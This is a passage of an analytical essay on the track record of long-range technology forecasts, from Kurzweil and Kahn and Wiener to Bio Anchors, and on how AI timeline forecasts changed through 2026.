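Some of the misses were merely early. Luu marked Kurzweil wrong for predicting that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field, a prediction that looks much less foolish now. Kurzweil also expected nanotube lattices to be the dominant material for computing by 2019, but they have not replaced silicon. A grader who only checks whether something happened by the stated date treats both misses alike. Karnofsky suggested that Kurzweil will look prescient, if a little early, if the most important century hypothesis turns out to be true. He may be right, but a record that looks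 good only if the hypothesis is true can't be used as evidence for it.

### *The Year 2000*

Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 technologies gives Karnofsky better support. Muehlhauser took the 45% figure from a 2002 paper by Richard Albright, who had asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge the list. They rated each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

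The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, cheap missile defense, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. They differed greatly over how many forecasts had come true and disagreed most about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

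Muehlhauser's charge that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident depends on how one reads a single passage. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They may have meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive, or that 90–95% of them each had a good chance of arriving, which could be as low as 65%.

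Muehlhauser chose the first reading because of the book's next list, 25 "less likely" innovations that the authors rated as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, the authors must have given each of the original hundred more than an 83% chance. The argument is neat, but it assumes a lot of precision in a loosely written book. The charge of overconfidence doesn't depend on it, since even at 65% each the authors should have expected about 65 successes, and they got 45.

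Karnofsky focuses on the 45% because he thinks it fits a pattern in which people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but undermine the result by sounding certain. Two of the three writers fit the pattern, but the similar percentages may be a coincidence. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they considered very likely, and nobody knows how likely Asimov and Clarke thought theirs were. There is also no baseline, such as a 1967 poll in which other experts judged the same 100 innovations.

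Karnofsky also mentions two studies from Muehlhauser's 2019 review that reported accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. He had read only their abstracts, and he admitted that the rates are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were, so the studies provide little support for his case or Cowen's.

### Forecasts with probabilities

Forecasts with probabilities avoid some of these problems, because a grader can check their calibration. Karnofsky cites a 2021 analysis of the forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus that included questions running for five years or more. But he found it hard to tell whether the forecasters had done well, or whether the questions resembled the ones he cared about.

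Tetlock's work is the best-known evidence for the pessimistic view. In *Superforecasting*, he wrote that he, Daniel Kahneman and Nassim Taleb saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" and the occasional lucky hit. Luu thinks technology may be easier to predict. Someone in 1980 could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, while nobody could have foreseen the chain of accidents that set off the Arab Spring.

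Results that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2023 suggest that accuracy depends on the subject within politics too. They examined probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for slow-changing matters 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, namely which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on borders. This is better evidence than a hit rate alone because both groups answered the same questions, so the non-specialists serve as a baseline. It counts against the view that all long-range forecasting is hopeless and against the assumption that any expert can do it. However, neither question involves inventing something that has never existed.

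### Why nobody can rank the percentages

It is tempting to put all these figures in order and see where the three writers come.

| Predictions | Usual horizon | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yegge, graded by Luu | 5–10 years | predictions true as written, with half points | 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener, graded by Albright's panel | up to 33 years | forecasts with an average of "Okay" or better | 45% |
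| Kurzweil on 2009, Armstrong's first group | 10 years | ratings of "true" or "weakly true" | 42% |
| The three writers, graded by Arb | 30 years or more | clear hits, with near misses as failures | 37% |
| Kurzweil on 2019, Armstrong's volunteers | 20 years | ratings of "true" or "weakly true" | 24% |
| Dixon, graded by Luu | mostly under 20 years | predictions true as written | 10% |
| Kurzweil, graded by Luu | mostly 10–20 years | predictions true as written | 7% |

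The order means very little, because Kurzweil appears three times and his score ranges from 7% to 42% depending on who graded him, which predictions they used and what they counted. If Luu had graded Kahn and Wiener, or Albright's panel had graded Dixon, Dixon might well have swapped places with Kahn and Wiener.

The number of predictions also depends on the grader. Kaku expected microprocessors to become as cheap as scrap paper and based many other predictions on that one. Luu counted them all as a single failure, whereas Arb split one sentence of Clarke's about robots into several entries. A grader who splits up a writer's successes and groups the failures together can raise the score considerably without changing any verdict.

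The difficulty of the predictions matters even more, and the percentages ignore it. A grader would need to know what other people expected at the time, and hardly anyone wrote that down. In a comment on Armstrong's 2013 post, a reader suggested collecting new predictions from Kurzweil, asking ordinary people which ones they believed, and comparing the results ten years later. Another reader thought there might be no need to wait, because they had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school, when it was new, and remembered noting in the margins which predictions they agreed with. They promised to check whether the book was still at home.

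## Does a fair record support taking AI forecasts seriously?

Without a baseline, nobody can say exactly how good the old predictions were. Karnofsky thinks a rough answer is enough, because AI forecasts would deserve attention even if they were no better than the three writers' guesses, and they are probably better, since people have put far more work into them.

### An even chance of Asimov or Heinlein

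Karnofsky doesn't put a figure on his remark that AI forecasts may be like Asimov's or like Heinlein's, but his tables make it easy. Asimov got 48% of his difficult predictions right and Heinlein got 6%. If a reader thinks both comparisons equally likely, the chance that an AI forecast comes true is:

0.5 × 48% + 0.5 × 6% = 27%

Karnofsky thinks such odds suffice because the stakes are so high. Homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely than 27%.

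It is less clear what the 27% applies to. If it is the chance of transformative AI this century, it is well below Karnofsky's 2021 estimate of two-thirds, and slightly below the one in three that he told Cowen was about the lowest reasonable estimate. Combining it with his minimum figures for the later steps gives a 13% chance that humans lose their primacy and a 7% chance that a stable galactic civilization follows, which are still substantial. But if each of the three steps were a separate difficult prediction with a 27% chance, the chance of all three coming true would be only 2%.

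The even split is arbitrary too. Treating the Heinlein comparison as three times as likely as the Asimov one gives 16%. Counting near misses as failures lowers the original 27% to 21%, while including Clarke with equal weight raises it to 37%. None of these figures is negligible, which supports Karnofsky's case, but they all depend on the assumption that transformative AI is typical of the predictions Arb called difficult.

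### A much larger claim

Critics can object that Karnofsky has chosen the wrong reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. RationalActor raised doubts of this kind under Karnofsky's LessWrong post, about both digital people and AI that does science. A record of predictions about spacecraft and telephones may be little help in judging forecasts of either.

Arb's difficulty ratings don't solve this. According to a note in its Clarke spreadsheet, Arb grouped ratings of 4 and 5 together because only three predictions had earned a 5, the rating for predictions with no trend behind them. Clarke's hit rate on difficult predictions is therefore mostly based on claims that were somewhat ahead of a trend or unusually specific. The scale also doesn't measure how much a predicted event would change the world. Bio Anchors extrapolates existing trends in computing, so a grader could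 reasonably give its forecast a 3, the same rating Arb gave to a prediction about microphones that adjust their own volume.

The spreadsheet contains a few predictions about AI from the book *July 20, 2019*. One was that AI would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" in 2019, which Arb marked as a near miss. Another was that program-writing computers would force thousands of programmers to retrain. Arb marked that wrong, though it looks more premature than foolish now that AI agents write software. These predictions are closer to Karnofsky's subject than most of the data, but they are too few to give a useful hit rate.

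A hit rate wouldn't give the probability of a new claim, even if it came from a large set of similar predictions. Asimov's 48% describes only the predictions he chose to make. A reader in 1964 who knew the figure could not have used it to tell his correct prediction about Mars from his wrong one about hovering vehicles. The same rate also can't apply to every claim a thoughtful person might make. If one such person predicts that transformative AI will arrive by 2060 and another predicts that it won't, the two predictions can't both have a 27% chance of being right, because their probabilities must add up to 100%.

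The record is better evidence against the view that long-range prediction is hopeless. It includes enough successes, such as Asimov's prediction about reading on a phone's screen, to make it unreasonable to reject a forecast merely because it concerns events decades away.

### Predicting what technology will do to the world

Cowen has since restated his doubt in a form that is harder to rebut by citing the old predictions. In 2023 he wrote that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He thought people could predict the short-term results of such radical technologies, but not the medium- or long-term ones. He considered existential risk from AI (the risk that it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future) a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and he wanted society to press ahead.

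This claim is about a technology's effects, and someone could accept it while agreeing that engineers' future inventions are fairly predictable. Arb's categories allow a rough test, because subtracting Karnofsky's technology-only figures from his totals leaves the predictions that also involved the economy or culture.

| Writer | Right, technology alone | Right, technology with the economy or culture |
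|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did worse when their predictions involved society, whether or not near misses count as failures. Some of these samples are small, and social predictions may be harder to grade, but the pattern supports Cowen's view. Much of the "most important century" hypothesis is about effects, such as who will be in charge after transformative AI arrives and how long their civilizations will last.

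Cowen's optimism doesn't follow from this, as Scott Alexander argued in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict the outcome, but the uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring.

Past cases don't settle the matter either. Someone might say that no major invention since agriculture has killed humanity, so the risk from AI is close to zero. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human ancestry, and wiped it out each time, which would put the risk close to 100%. LessWrong users call this exchange "reference class tennis". To choose between the comparisons, a person needs reasons to think AI is more like past inventions than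 like a more intelligent species, or the reverse.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. He had just explained that people can't find a probability by listing possible futures and counting them, and dividing the future into "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't" does the same thing with only two futures. His own 33% estimate for human extinction came from thinking about the question at length. He shows that Cowen can't infer safety from uncertainty, but not that anyone is good at predicting the effects of radical technologies.

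### Effort and respectability

Karnofsky also expects AI forecasts to be better than the writers' guesses. By 2022, surveys had collected the opinions of hundreds of AI researchers, and Open Philanthropy staff had spent thousands of hours on reports that weighed arguments and counterarguments. Karnofsky and most of the reports' authors had done calibration training, in which people practice giving probabilities and then check how often they were right. He called this "moderate effort", compared with the writers' "extremely little effort", but left open how much it should help. He also linked to a report on calibration at Open Philanthropy, but noted that it covered grant investigators, not the people who had researched AI timelines.

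John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in a comment on Karnofsky's post that the extra work would make forecasts somewhat worse. He thought the best comparison was with consulting firms and think tanks, whose staff try to look respectable as well as to be accurate. He saw the same desire to look respectable in the surveys and in Open Philanthropy's reports.

Arb's data collector, technicalities, replied that this bias seemed fairly small at Open Philanthropy, which was willing to study very strange subjects. The three writers had their own bias because they wanted to entertain people, and Heinlein could not admit mistakes. technicalities asked for examples and suggested Bio Anchors.

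Wentworth instead chose an Open Philanthropy report on the risks of nanotechnology. It opened with an official US government definition, but he thought the rest relied on a looser, intuitive idea of nanotechnology. Most of it was a summary of reports by the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society, used to judge whether a key technology was feasible. He said he objected to this style of reasoning, however strange the topic.

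Wentworth's examples show how a wish to look official can affect a report, but they don't show that this effect outweighs the benefits of more time and more criticism. He said he wouldn't try to argue that larger point, and neither he nor technicalities had scores for think-tank forecasts. In a related criticism, Luu said he thought probabilities help only when they come from a real understanding of the subject, and that forecasters who add them to weak reasoning are copying the outward habits of good forecasters.

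### The guesses inside Bio Anchors

Luu's main example was Bio Anchors, the report that Karnofsky relied on most. In it, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She based this estimate on a weighted average of several biological comparisons, including one to all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is when a company can afford enough computation to train the model.

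Luu, drawing on a critique by the blogger nostalgebraist, argued that the forecast from Cotra's model depends mostly on how much cheaper computation becomes. The model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if hardware does not improve, and 88% if computation is unlimited and free. Luu objected that Cotra, who was not a hardware expert, had essentially guessed this input. He would have had more trust in a plain guess of 80% than in a model that makes a guess look like a result.

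Luu had to correct one of his figures. He had written that a sixfold improvement in hardware would raise the chance from 34% to 52%, which would make the model absurdly sensitive. A LessWrong commenter, who disclosed being married to Cotra, found the mistake. The 34% figure assumed no improvement, and the 52% figure assumed an 864-fold improvement (144 × 6). Luu called the error fairly major but kept his conclusion.

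The commenter also defended the model. Cotra's estimates of the computation that transformative AI might need spanned about 20 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An 864-fold improvement covers about three of them, or 15% of the range, so a rise of 18 percentage points is about what one would expect. Moving from 34% to 78% takes about seven orders of magnitude, and the commenter thought physics and ordinary extrapolation leave less uncertainty than that about hardware. The amount of computation needed for training was more uncertain.

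Karnofsky had already defended the hardware assumption on Cold Takes, in his reply to Matthew Barnett. Bio Anchors includes a more cautious forecast in which hardware efficiency doubles every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, and never exceeds 10,000 times its level at the time. That forecast still gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, so the result doesn't depend on one optimistic growth rate. Luu could fairly answer that the cap is also a guess.

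### What has happened since

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reported that, according to better data, Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation, the input that Luu distrusted, but far off on algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition and adjusted its result toward slower progress. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

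Small differences in annual growth compound quickly. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update implied that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) would grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the increase Alexander says the model requires. At the later estimate of 10.7-fold a year, it would take about 12 years. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

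So the critics were right that the forecast depended on poorly supported inputs, but they mostly blamed the wrong one. Unlike the three writers, Cotra had written down each of her inputs, so Crox could find the bad one and replace it.

That flexibility can also make the model's forecasts harder to trust. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, recalled in a LessWrong discussion that he had replaced Cotra's inputs with ones he found more plausible and got a date of about 2030. Another participant asked why anyone should trust the model if it could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo replied that working with it had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

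*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives Cotra less credit. Multiplying rough guesses works well if each is within about a factor of two, since the product of five such guesses will typically be off by less than a factor of five. The method fails if one guess has no connection to reality, and averaging several bad comparisons doesn't help. A commenter added that any bureaucracy can commission a 169-page report and find a sincere author whose conclusion won't shock it.

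This repeats Wentworth's complaint, with a poor forecast to support it. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander considers typical of forecasts today. Cotra's cautious adjustment to algorithmic progress fits the complaint, but she had a technical reason for it, since researchers can tune their methods more easily to a narrow test than to a transformative model. We can't tell from one bad forecast whether a wish to seem respectable played any part.

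Many others also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters' poor result is some evidence against Karnofsky's claim that good forecasting habits improve AI forecasts, because superforecasters are best known for having those habits.

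Cotra was too cautious again in January 2026. Her median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best figure then was about five hours. In early March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, but she thought her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

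Some AI forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the numerical measures in the AI Futures Project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75%.

### What is still a forecast

Nobody has built AI that meets Karnofsky's definition of transformative, and his dates of 2036, 2060 and 2100 are all in the future, so his probabilities can't be scored yet. Many forecasters now expect such systems much sooner than he did.

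Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, which gives him a stake in the subject. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, quoted him as calling the arrival of advanced AI "maybe humanity's most important event ever".

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence came from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate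 and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

These forecasts have moved a lot in one year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported dates that were only slightly earlier. Even the fastest version of the forecasters' model then gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup from AI that they inferred from METR's figures three months later. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but so large a surprise is also a reason for caution about the new dates.

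Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but thought people read too much into them. Faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but not that the resulting systems will soon surpass experts in every other field, where progress may depend on data that is slow to collect. Others have become more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

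In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will set the pace of social change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

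If institutions delay AI's effects, forecasters could correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still expect the world to change sooner than it does.
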